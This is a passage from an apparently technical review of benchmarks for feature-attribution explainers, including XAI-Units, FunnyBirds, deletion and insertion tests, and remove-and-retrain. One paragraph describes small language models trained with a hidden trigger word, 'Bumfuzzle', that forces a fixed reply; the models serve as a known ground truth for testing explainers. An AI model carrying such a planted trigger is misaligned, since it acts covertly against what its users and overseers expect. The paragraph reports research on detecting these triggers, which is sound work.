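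(IBA restricts the information flowing through the network, and extremal perturbation searches for a small region that preserves the output.) Deletion ranked the explainers identically in both cases, so its better agreement comes entirely from a change in the F1 ranking. According to the captions, the F1 ranks count only the winning colour's pixels in the disrupted case and all coloured pixels in the undisrupted one. This probably explains why IBA, which gives no negative attributions, drops from second place to last. In one passage, the appendix also describes the "undisrupted" network as still having its extra channels. The general warning about unfamiliar inputs is sound, but these correlations are weak evidence for the size of the problem.

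The correlations for the white-pixel network were between 0.94 and 1.00. Zhang and colleagues had adapted the tests to count how many removed pixels changed the remainder. This is the same as counting white pixels, so the tests measured the ground truth itself.

### Unit tests in XAI-Units

Software engineers use unit tests to check one small piece of behaviour at a time, and Lee and colleagues designed XAI-Units on the same principle. Besides the weighted sums and logical formulas described earlier, it includes these tests:

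| Test | What the network does | Expected attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | A yes-or-no feature c switches the weight of x | Current weight times x for x, and 0 for c |
| Cancellation | c = 1 removes the effect of x | Weight times x for x, and the same amount with the opposite sign for c |
| Pertinent negative | A value of 0 changes the output | Change in output when the feature becomes 0 |
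| Shattered gradient | The slope changes abruptly | None, only a stability score |
| Uncertainty | Some features add equally to every class's score | 0 for those features |

The pertinent-negative test checks whether an explainer assigns importance to a feature when its value of zero matters, such as a heart rate of zero. But the definition of the true attribution, as printed, replaces the feature with 0. If the heart rate is already 0, the replacement changes nothing, so the true attribution is 0, which is the wrong answer the test was meant to detect.

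Lee and colleagues use ReLU(x − 100) to show how abruptly attributions can change. Moving x from 99.99 to 100.01 changes the output by only 0.01, but Gradient × Input jumps from 0 to 100.01. Their stability score measures how much attributions change after a small change in the input. On the hand-built network, Shapley sampling, which averages over random orders of the features, had the lowest instability at 0.83, while the three gradient-based methods each scored 1.90. On trained networks, Gradient × Input rose to 97 and Shapley sampling only to 1.00. A good stability score doesn't show that attributions are correct, because an explainer that always returned the same numbers would score a perfect 0.

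The uncertainty test revealed a software bug. DeepLIFT should assign zero to a feature that adds equally to every class's score, because such a feature doesn't change the probabilities. But its error on the hand-built network was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular library that applied a normalization step at the wrong point. After they fixed the bug, the error was 0. On trained networks the faulty version's error was 0.002, so an ordinary test would probably have missed the bug.

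### A cancellation worked by hand

A network that returns 2x if c = 0 and 0 if c = 1 outputs 0 for the input x = 3, c = 1. To explain this output, XAI-Units starts from a baseline of (0, 0) and restores x first, which raises the output from 0 to 6. Restoring c then lowers it back to 0, so the expected attributions are 6 for x and −6 for c.

This answer depends on the baseline and on the order:

| Reference | Summary | x | c |
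|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, c = 0 | Restore x, then c | 6 | −6 |
| x = 0, c = 0 | Restore c, then x | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0, c = 0 | Shapley value | 3 | −3 |
| x = 5, c = 0 | Restore x, then c | −4 | −6 |
| x = 0, c = 1 | Any order | 0 | 0 |

A baseline of c = 0 means "not cancelled". That is hardly neutral when half the data are cancelled, which is the default according to XAI-Units' *datagenerator.conflicting* documentation. With a background sample in which x averages 0 and c is 1 half the time, independently of x, the Shapley values shrink to 1.5 and −1.5.

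Scores of 6 and −6 are useful because they show a conflict that scores of 0 and 0 would hide. In Lee and colleagues' example, a normal temperature suggests that a patient is at low risk, unless the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. A doctor would want to see both facts. *CAFE* (2023) argues that existing methods often miss such conflicts, and illustrates this with a network that returns 1 when two binary inputs match. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), both Shapley values are 0, although changing either input alone would change the output.

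The interaction test uses the opposite order, restoring c before x. If the weight on x is 2 when c = 0 and 5 when c = 1, the input (3, 1) gives 15, and the expected attributions are 15 for x and 0 for c. Restoring x first would give 6 and 9, and the Shapley values are 10.5 and 4.5. A cancellation is an interaction in which one of the weights is 0, so the two tests give different true values for the same function.

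The choice of order affects which methods win. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| Explainer | Cancellation, hand-built | Cancellation, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
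| LIME (lasso) | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

On the hand-built cancellation network, the gradient-based methods return 0 for both features in a cancelled pair. In the worked example, they are off by 6 for each feature, while exact Shapley values are off by 3. The squared error for Shapley values is a quarter of that for the gradient-based methods, so a method that computed Shapley values exactly would score about 0.044. Most of the 0.055 for Shapley sampling therefore comes from the difference between the Shapley definition and the one used for the ground truth. If Lee and colleagues had used the order from their interaction test, the gradient-based methods would have scored a perfect 0.

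KernelSHAP's error has another source. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP's weighted regression recovers exact Shapley values, so it has the same target as Shapley sampling. The cancellation data have 20 features, which form over a million subsets, and KernelSHAP probably sampled too few of them. Returning 0 for every feature would have given an error of about 0.26, well below KernelSHAP's 0.470.

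### From hand-built to trained networks

When a network's computation is known, a researcher can trace an error to its cause, as with the Captum fault. Akhavan Rahnama points out that if anyone could read the true importance of each feature from a black box, nobody would need explainers. Researchers can read it from hand-built networks because these aren't black boxes, but explainers may behave differently on trained networks.

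Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that fails in a simple controlled setting can also be unreliable in a complex one. They also show similar-looking heat maps from a network trained on photographs, though nobody knows the correct heat maps for that network. Lee and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over. They point out that their model is guaranteed to match the data, that their tests imitate situations found in practice, and that the package includes trained networks for comparison.

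Integrated Gradients failed on the hand-built cancellation network but did much better on trained ones, so failure on the hand-built network did not predict failure on the trained versions. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, which leaves fewer zero slopes.

The networks' behaviour between legal inputs may also matter. For x = 3, both 2x(1 − c) and ReLU(2x − 100c) return 6 when c = 0 and 0 when c = 1. Integrated Gradients also uses values such as c = 0.5, which never occur in the data. For the input x = 3, c = 1 and a baseline of (0, 0), it assigns 3 to x and −3 to c in the product, but 0 to both in the ReLU version, because the slope there is zero all along the path. Shapley values with the same baseline use only legal values of c, so they are the same for both functions. This would explain why the results of Shapley sampling on the interaction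 test barely changed between hand-built and trained networks, while those of the gradient-based methods were perfect on the hand-built networks and middling or worse on the trained ones.

How well an attribution method works also depends on the network's design in Hao's networks. Two of them solve the letter-pair task perfectly, one by counting letters and the other by tracking a state. Hao deleted letters in order of attribution until no pair remained. Integrated Gradients required deleting 47.5% of the string on the counting network, close to the best possible 42.7%, but 94.9% on the state-tracking network, about the same as deleting at random. Hao concludes that nobody can tell whether a method suits a trained network without knowing what kind of computation the network performs.

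Rankings of explainers may carry over between models better than their scores do. Lee and colleagues also trained two versions of a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". Both always gave the reply, but one had lost most of its other abilities and solved 8% of a set of maths problems, compared with about 50% for the other. The explainer that removes one word at a time scored a perfect 1.00 for crediting the trigger word in the damaged model and 0.08 in the more capable one, but all five explainers ranked in the same order on both models.

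## Synthetic birds with removable parts

Researchers can also measure true feature values in a normally trained network by removing features and rerunning the network. This works only if the network treats a removed feature as missing rather than as something new, which is hard to ensure with photographs.

### Blanked regions that look like puzzles

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. When half of each image was blacked out, the predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The prediction for a photograph of a flatworm changed to crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, whether the missing patches were important or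 not.

Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. If a benchmark used the drop in output as a patch's true value, that value would partly measure how much the masked picture looked like a puzzle. LIME also blanks out regions, so it has the same problem. When they ran LIME with eight different replacement colours, the top regions agreed across colours barely more than random explanations would.

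Two remedies worked. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches, can leave some patches out, and its predictions stayed sensible when it did. Retraining the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out also reduced the bias.

### How the birds work

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built the *FunnyBirds* dataset around the second remedy. Each image is a 3D rendering of a cartoon bird with a neutral body and five removable parts. The researchers designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which can form 2,592 combinations, and randomly chose 50 of these as the classes. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary at random. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and a human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

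Removing a beak means rendering the scene again without it, so that whatever was behind it becomes visible. The part's true value is the resulting fall in the logit for the correct class, which is the network's score for that class before scores are converted to probabilities.

Half of the training images had between zero and five parts removed at random. A bird with a missing part may fit several classes, so the training target gives equal probability to every class that has all the remaining parts. The network has therefore seen birds without beaks during training and learned what to predict for them.

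Training the network on birds with missing parts comes close to conditional removal, because the network learns to predict the class from the parts that remain. The experimenters don't have to estimate a conditional distribution, because they know which classes fit those parts. However, the network also learns to classify birds when any single part is missing, which makes the true values smaller.

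### Six tests of an explanation

Most explainers score pixels, so the benchmark adds up the attributions inside each part's outline, slightly widened to include the edges. It counts a part as important if it holds more than a certain share of the total attribution. Hesse and colleagues then apply six tests:

- Single deletion compares the ranking of the five parts by attribution with their ranking by true value. The score is ½ + ½ρ, where ρ is the average rank correlation, so 0.5 means no correlation and 0 means a completely reversed order.
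- The preservation check keeps only the important parts and tests whether the prediction stays the same.
- The deletion check removes the important parts and tests whether the prediction changes.
- The synthetic data check tests whether the important parts cover a set that is enough to identify the class.
- Distractibility penalizes an explanation for including any part or background object whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%.
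- Target sensitivity asks for explanations of two other classes, each of which shares two parts with the bird, and tests whether each explanation favours the right pair.

Recent papers still evaluate new methods this way, including *ConEx* (2026) and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). According to the latter, the protocol tries importance thresholds from 0.01 to 0.50 and selects the one with the best trade-off between omitting parts and including too many. The completeness scores below combine the four tests that use this threshold, so they show explainers at a favourable setting. Correctness is the single-deletion score, and contrastivity is target sensitivity.

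| Explainer and network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet (its own explanation) | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients, VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| RISE, VGG16 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
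| RISE, ResNet-50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| LIME, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

VGG16 is an older convolutional network, and BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image. Correctness was the weakest dimension overall. Integrated Gradients' score of 0.59 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18, and the best score for any pairing of explainer and network, 0.79 for RISE on a vision transformer, corresponds to 0.58. Hesse and colleagues suggest that explainers can find the important areas but can't reliably rank them, or that an attribution map is too simple a summary of the network.

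The benchmark treats LIME's output as a yes-or-no map, which has no importance scores to rank, and by convention counts the missing results as 0 in LIME's mean. But LIME does compute a weight for each image segment, and the benchmark could have used those weights. The mean of 0.29 is therefore a poor measure of LIME's accuracy.

### The same idea on photographs

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, adapted single deletion to ImageNet. They divided each photograph into 16 square patches and fine-tuned the networks on images, half of which had one patch blanked out. The fine-tuned networks were about as accurate as before on complete images. The true value of a patch is again the drop in the logit when it is blanked out.

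Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 changed which general-purpose explainer came first. Before fine-tuning, Grad-CAM led with a rank correlation of 0.342, compared with 0.261 for Integrated Gradients with random baselines. Afterward, Integrated Gradients led with 0.255, compared with 0.236 for Grad-CAM. The two full rankings were still similar, with a correlation of 0.89, so missingness bias affected which explainer came first more than it affected the overall order.

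The study also suggests how well networks learn to cope with missing patches. When the researchers deleted whichever patch did the most damage, the original ResNet-50 classified 42% of the images correctly and the fine-tuned one 54%. Some of that improvement comes from no longer mistaking the blank for something else. Some may come from making better use of the other 15 patches, in which case the fine-tuned network has different true values from the original.

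Even when removing a part creates no unfamiliar images, the true values depend on how the part is removed. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) used FunnyBirds to test a simple method that removes each part and records the size of the change in output. The method's average rank correlation with the true values was 0.91 when those values were computed with the same kind of removal, but 0.32 when they were computed by filling in the part from its surroundings or covering it with background texture. The networks may not have seen such edited images in training, so missingness bias could explain part of the gap.

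### When no single part is necessary

A FunnyBird usually has more parts than a network needs to identify it. With 50 classes drawn at random from 2,592 combinations of parts, a bird without its tail still fits only one class about 86% of the time, and a bird without its eyes about 96% of the time. For roughly two-thirds of classes, a bird could lose any one of its five parts and the other four would still identify its class.

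For those classes, an ideal network's probability wouldn't change when any single part was removed, so all five true values would be zero on the probability scale. The benchmark avoids these ties by using logits, but differences between logits can be unimportant for the prediction. If removing a part lowers the correct class's logit from 14 to 11 while the other 49 classes stay at 0, the probability falls only from 99.996% to 99.92%. The benchmark would still rank that part above one whose removal lowered the logit by 2.

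Lei You's results suggest that some effects on the ResNet-50 were negative. The simple removal method ignores the sign of the change, and its correlation with the signed ground truth was 1.00 on VGG16 but 0.76 on the ResNet-50, most likely because removing a part sometimes raised the ResNet's score for the correct class. Small or negative effects may partly explain the explainers' low correctness scores on that network.

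Redundant parts raise the same problem as the OR model described earlier, where removing either input alone has no effect. Suppose a network adds 10 to a class's score if it detects the tail, or if it detects both the wings and the beak. The eyes add 1 and the feet add nothing, so a complete bird scores 11.

| Part | Fall when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 0 | 6.67 |
| Wings | 0 | 1.67 |
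| Beak | 0 | 1.67 |
| Eyes | 1 | 1 |
| Feet | 0 | 0 |

Single deletion makes the eyes the most important part, although they contribute only 1 of the 11 points. It also can't distinguish the tail from the feet. An explainer that returned the exact Shapley values would have a rank correlation of −0.36 with this ground truth and a score of 0.32, worse than the 0.5 expected from random scores.

The tests also conflict in this example. Marking only the tail passes the preservation check, because the tail alone keeps the score at 10. But it fails the deletion check, because the wings and beak keep the score high when the tail is removed. Passing both checks requires marking the tail and either the wings or the beak, but distractibility penalizes all three as irrelevant.

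Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. They argue that the full model is too complicated to serve as an explanation, so some simplification is needed, and that most explainers give each feature its own score. In the ImageNet study, they add that there is no single correct answer to how simple the approximation should be. This is a fair defence of simplifying, but Shapley values also give each part its own score, and they take combinations of parts into account.

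FunnyBirds would be a good place to use exact Shapley values. Five parts have only 32 subsets, so computing the values for all 500 test birds would take 16,000 runs of the network. The training images already include birds with any number of missing parts, so every subset falls within the training distribution. The ImageNet version would be harder to extend, because 16 patches have 65,536 subsets and the fine-tuning covers only single missing patches.

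Using Shapley values as the truth would probably change the rankings, since each summary favours explainers that compute it. Lei You found this on PartImageNet, a set of photographs with labelled object parts, where the truth was the effect of removing one part. Scores from removing each part in turn had a rank correlation of 0.477 with that truth, compared with 0.433 for exact Shapley values over the same parts. BagNet benefits for a related reason, because it adds up the evidence from small patches, so deleting a patch removes roughly that patch's own contribution. On the ImageNet test it scored 0.797, more than three times the best result for an explainer on the ResNet-50.

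### One value spread over many pixels

The September 2026 benchmark by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also extends FunnyBirds to silhouettes and time series. Its tabular experiment used small steps, but here it measures a part's true value by removing the part, as FunnyBirds does. It then gives every pixel of the part the same true value and compares this map with the explainer's pixel by pixel, whereas FunnyBirds adds up the explainer's attributions within each part.

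Assigning a part's full effect to each of its pixels gives large parts more weight. Suppose removing a beak of 100 pixels lowers the output by 4, and removing wings of 900 pixels lowers it by 1. Giving every beak pixel a 4 and every wing pixel a 1 produces totals of 400 and 900, so the wings hold 69% of the true importance. An explainer that gave the beak 80% of the credit and the wings 20%, in line with the measured effects, would have a similarity of only 0.51 to this pixel map, even if it spread the credit evenly within each part. An explainer that matched the map perfectly would rank the two parts in the wrong order on the original FunnyBirds test.

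It also penalizes attributions that concentrate on a few pixels. If an explainer divided the credit between the parts exactly as the pixel map does, but placed it on the tenth of each part's pixels nearest the edge, its similarity would be 0.1. In a silhouette, the information is at the edge, because the inside of a wing looks the same as the inside of a tail. The original test would add up the credit within each part, regardless of where in the part it fell.

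### Silhouettes

To make the silhouettes, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned every bird pixel white and every background pixel black. Some classes differed only in colour, so they dropped three and kept 47. They removed a part by setting its pixels to black. Removing a tail this way looks natural, but removing the eyes leaves a hole inside the outline of the head. Unless the training silhouettes had similar holes, these images would be unfamiliar to the model, a problem the original dataset avoids.

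They measured similarity and a version of AUC that compares important pixels with randomly chosen ones.

| Explainer | What it scores | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Pixels | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | Pixels | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | Pixels | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | Pixels, using coarse random masks | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | Segments | 0.342 | 0.848 |
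| LIME | Segments | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME has the highest AUC and the lowest similarity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP start with a segmentation algorithm that separates the bird from the background. This gives them a high AUC, although they divide the credit badly among the parts.

Separating the bird from the background in a black-and-white image doesn't require the network. An explanation that coloured the whole bird evenly would have an AUC of 0.93 if the bird covered 14% of the image. LIME's AUC may therefore be due mostly to its segments. KernelSHAP used the same segmentation method, so its lower AUC must have another cause. One possible cause is the number of samples, which was 25 for KernelSHAP and 1,500 for LIME.

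The similarity scores are harder to interpret than the averages suggest. For Integrated Gradients, the standard deviation across images was 0.430, which is very large for a score between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.380. At least two-thirds of the images must have scored below 0.2 or above 0.8, and at least an eighth above 0.8. It would be surprising for a noisy pixel map to match a truth that is flat across whole parts so closely. These high scores might come from unusual cases, such as images where removing any part hardly changed the output, so the gradient methods' narrow lead is weak evidence that they explain the network better. (The standard deviation printed for KernelSHAP, 1.210, is impossible for such a score and repeats the figure from another column.)

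### Outlines as time series

For the time series, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues followed the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance of every point from the bird's centre. The longest series has 1,251 steps. Each part of the bird corresponds to a stretch of the series. To remove a part, they deleted it from the image and traced the outline again. They kept the centre fixed so that each step would refer to the same place before and after removal, but a fixed centre can't guarantee this. If removing a tail shortens the outline by 150 steps, every later point moves 150 steps earlier, and the change in output partly reflects that shift.

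The classifier's F1 score was 0.63, much lower than the silhouette classifier's 0.89. As in the tabular experiment, this doesn't invalidate the true values.

| Explainer | What it scores or masks | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Smooth stretches | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | Single steps | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, windows | Windows of 10% of the series | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP, regions | Regions | 0.386 | 0.490 |
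| KernelSHAP | Single steps | 0.007 | 0.500 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP failed because it treats each time step as an independent feature, and that its small background sample may have contributed. T-SHAP, a version of SHAP for time series, used the same kind of background sample with longer units and scored 0.424, which supports the first explanation over the second. But LIME also rated single steps and scored 0.442, so small units can't be the whole explanation.

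Random positive numbers on all 1,251 steps would have a similarity of about 0.7 with a truth spread evenly over the series, and a fair score even if the truth covered only half of it. For a score as low as KernelSHAP's 0.007, an explainer has to put nearly all its credit on very few steps, perhaps nine if the truth is evenly spread. This also fits the AUC of almost exactly 0.5 on every series, because nearly all the steps would be tied at zero. The cause could be a setting that keeps only a handful of features or a regression with too few samples for so many features.

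### Units or explainers?

The silhouette and time-series results can't fully separate the effect of the units from the effect of the explainer, because the explainers used different units and sampling budgets as well as different methods. Lei You's PartImageNet results come closer to separating them. Three methods that worked directly with the labelled parts had rank correlations with the ground truth between 0.433 and 0.478, while RISE and Integrated Gradients, which score pixels, had 0.299 and 0.289. The correlations differed much less within each group than between the groups. But the first group also removed whole parts, as the benchmark did, so its lead reflects both the units and the removal method.

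Changing only the units of the benchmark had less effect on the ranking. In the ImageNet study, Hesse and colleagues divided the images into 4, 16 or 64 patches. The correlation between rankings was 0.93 for 4 and 16 patches, and 0.90 for 16 and 64. Scores fell as the patches became smaller, and with 64 patches most explainers scored between 0 and 0.06. Grad-CAM and related methods, which produce coarse maps, did slightly better with larger patches.

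A more direct test would be to run LIME and KernelSHAP on the silhouettes with the true parts as features. This would remove the segmentation error, and with only six parts, counting the body, KernelSHAP could evaluate all 64 subsets and avoid sampling error. Any remaining gap would come from the difference between Shapley values and single deletion, or from spreading each part's value over its pixels.

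## Deletion scores, retraining and a study with fraud analysts

Most models that people want to explain have no labelled parts, hand-set weights or known formula, so researchers often evaluate explanations of them without true feature values. They alter the input in the order an explanation suggests and measure how the model responds, or they show the explanation to people and observe what they do. Researchers still have to choose a removal rule when they test the model, and decide what counts as useful when they study people.

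### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the deletion and insertion tests described earlier. Each score is the area under the curve of the predicted probability, so a lower score is better for deletion and a higher one is better for insertion. The researchers prefer these tests to outlines drawn by people because a network may rely on the background.

Petsiuk and colleagues represented removed regions differently in each test. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a network can often guess what was in a small blurred region. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because an oval patch on a plain canvas may look like a balloon. Every explainer also got a higher insertion score when the test started from a blurred image.

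The values used to replace removed features can determine which explainer scores best. For example, the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ outputs 7 for the input (2, 3), and the features average 1.5 and 0. An explainer with a baseline of zeros returns attributions of (4, 3), so x₁ is removed first. An explainer with a baseline of averages returns (1, 3), so x₂ is removed first.

| First feature removed | Output if the test uses zeros | Output if the test uses averages |
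|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 6 |
| x₂ | 4 | 4 |

Each explainer produces the larger drop when the test uses that explainer's baseline. In any additive model, the best possible deletion order ranks features by their contributions measured from the test's own replacement values, so the test has an unstated ground truth.

Covert and colleagues warn about this in *Explaining by Removing* and demonstrate it with a set of tests. They explained a network's error on 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, then ran deletion with three ways of handling missing pixels. One replaced them with zeros. Another used a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the first one's predictions from incomplete images, which approximates conditional removal. The third used a new classifier trained on images with missing pixels. The table gives the results for Shapley values. Higher scores are better here because the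 curve tracks error instead of probability.

| How the test handles missing pixels | Zero baseline | Marginal removal | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 6.80 | 4.44 |
| Surrogate | 0.47 | 1.45 | 3.15 |
| New classifier | 0.69 | 1.78 | 3.73 |

Changing the test from zeros to the surrogate reverses the order completely. The new classifier also learns to predict from whatever pixels remain, so it too favours conditional removal and isn't a neutral test, even though none of the explainers uses it. Covert and colleagues add that it measures how much information the pixels contain, not how the original network used them.

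Widely used settings can have the same effect. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) scored three explainers on MNIST, with lower scores being better. With random noise as the replacement, plain gradients came first with 20.23 and LRP, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, came last with 25.19. With blurring, LRP came first with 19.31. A researcher who wanted a particular winner could search for a setting that produced it. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking explainers across many settings, which makes such a search less useful, though an average over settings still depends on which ones are included.

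*MambaLIFT* (2026) took a more careful approach. It chose average-colour replacement as its main test in advance, and its new explainer beat an older one on both configurations of an image network. It then repeated the test with blurring and reported that the lead did not hold on both configurations.

A paper can also introduce a new test along with a new explainer. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) modified RISE and compared it with the original. On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, the modified version improved the ordinary deletion score by 14% and a modified score called Deletion+ by 25%. A modified version of occlusion showed an advantage mainly on Deletion+.

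Deletion and insertion scores also depend on the image they start from. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion starts from the real image and so tests the network near it, whereas insertion starts from a black image far away. Sharp heat maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion, which the paper uses to explain why its own explainer leads on deletion and RISE leads on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because it stays closer to the input, which is reasonable but also favours the paper's own method.

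### Remove and retrain

A network may also fail on an altered image simply because it has never seen one like it, which was one of the problems in AttributionLab's check of deletion scores. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explainer.
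2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the explainer.

The training was repeated five times for each setting. When a random 90% of pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced, the original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained one reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

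The common explainers Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did surprisingly badly, usually lowering accuracy less than random removal did. (In Hooker and colleagues' own results, Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random when only 10% of pixels were removed, although they say all three did worse at every level.) VarGrad, which scores a pixel by how much its gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

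An appendix to the paper reports the opposite test, in which the new network sees only the pixels ranked highest. Here a good explainer should keep accuracy high. The ImageNet results are:

| Explainer | Accuracy after removing the top 90% | Accuracy after keeping only the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
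| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |

The two tests rank these six in opposite orders. VarGrad is clearly the best at removal but does worse than random at keeping. This reversal doesn't always happen, since VarGrad beat random on both tests with photographs of birds. But on ImageNet, the two tests give opposite answers about whether Integrated Gradients is better than random, even though they use the same explanations and the same replacement colour.

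One likely reason is the shape of the heat maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad tends to remove whole objects, while the simpler methods remove scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but can't recover a missing object. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar split on small colour photographs. With DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of pixels were removed. Extremal perturbation and Grad-CAM, which produce smooth maps, did best. When the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, its score rose to about the same level.

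### What retraining measures

Retraining produces a different network from the one whose predictions the explainer explained. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) uses information theory to describe how the accuracy available after retraining depends on what the altered images still reveal about the label, which is a property of the data. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR concerns a model's accuracy rather than any particular prediction, and that it still requires a decision about how to remove a feature.

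In the thermometer example, an explainer can correctly give the Celsius reading all the credit. When ROAR then removes that column and retrains, the new model uses the Fahrenheit reading instead, and accuracy doesn't change. Hooker and colleagues recognize that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone, so they test several levels of removal.

Their check on artificial data also assumes a ground truth about the data. They generated 16 features, four of which contained a signal, and treated a ranking with those four at the bottom as the worst possible. ROAR correctly gave this ranking a bad score, whereas deletion without retraining did not. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, so a model could use the other 12, which are suppressor variables, to remove noise from the four. If a model does this, the check counts an explainer as mistaken for assigning importance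 to the 12.

### Negative scores that reveal the label

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues think that ROAR's results for the common explainers are wrong, and they trace the error to negative attributions. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain, and these can be very informative.

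In handwritten digits, for example, the long stroke of a 7 looks like a 1, so in a picture of a 7 it may count against the answer "7" and get a negative score. In a picture of a 1, the same stroke gets a positive score. ROAR therefore erases the stroke from the 1s and leaves it in the 7s. The stroke was originally common to both digits, but after the removal only the 7s have it, and a retrained network can learn this. The extended version of the paper (2025) shows altered images in which a 7 resembles a 1 and a 9 resembles a 4.

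Cai and colleagues also offer a proof that such features always become more informative after removal, but it relies on an approximation that can fail. The leak does occur in cases like the 7 and the 1, but it isn't guaranteed. Suppose three classes are equally common, and a feature appears in every image of class B, 5% of class A and none of class C. At first the feature carries 0.17 bits of information about whether an image belongs to A, mostly because images that have it usually belong to B. After ROAR erases it from the B images, it carries only 0.03 bits.

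Hooker and colleagues' results allow a rough check on how much the signs of the scores matter. When they squared the scores before ranking them, which removes the signs, the simple explainers went from worse than random to slightly better than random. The signs can therefore account for the worse-than-random results, but not for most of VarGrad's lead, because squaring alone left the simple explainers far behind VarGrad.

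### Keeping the best pixels instead

The proposed remedy is to reverse the test, as in Hooker and colleagues' appendix: keep the highest-ranked pixels, retrain, and prefer the explainer that preserves the most accuracy. Hooker and colleagues had dismissed the reversed test because it barely separated the explainers. The extended version argues that Hooker and colleagues had compared signed scores with unsigned ones, which made ROAR seem to separate explainers better than it does.

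The table shows accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, when 90% of pixels are missing. ROAR keeps the lowest-ranked 10% and the new test keeps the highest-ranked 10%.

| Explainer | MNIST, ROAR (lower is better) | MNIST, keep (higher is better) | CIFAR10, ROAR | CIFAR10, keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% | 78.6% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Gradient | 88.9% | 94.4% | 74.1% | 72.6% |
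| SmoothGrad | 89.3% | 97.3% | 84.2% | 83.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 97.0% | 99.0% | 79.5% | 83.9% |

On MNIST, Integrated Gradients is the worst of the four under ROAR and the best under the new test. The tenth of the pixels it ranks highest is enough for 99.0% accuracy, the same as the complete images, but the tenth it ranks lowest is enough for 97.0%. The extended version suggests reading the two tests together, since the highest-ranked pixels should be more useful than the lowest-ranked ones. Integrated Gradients meets this condition on all three small datasets. Gradient and SmoothGrad fail it on CIFAR10 and on STL10, another photograph dataset.

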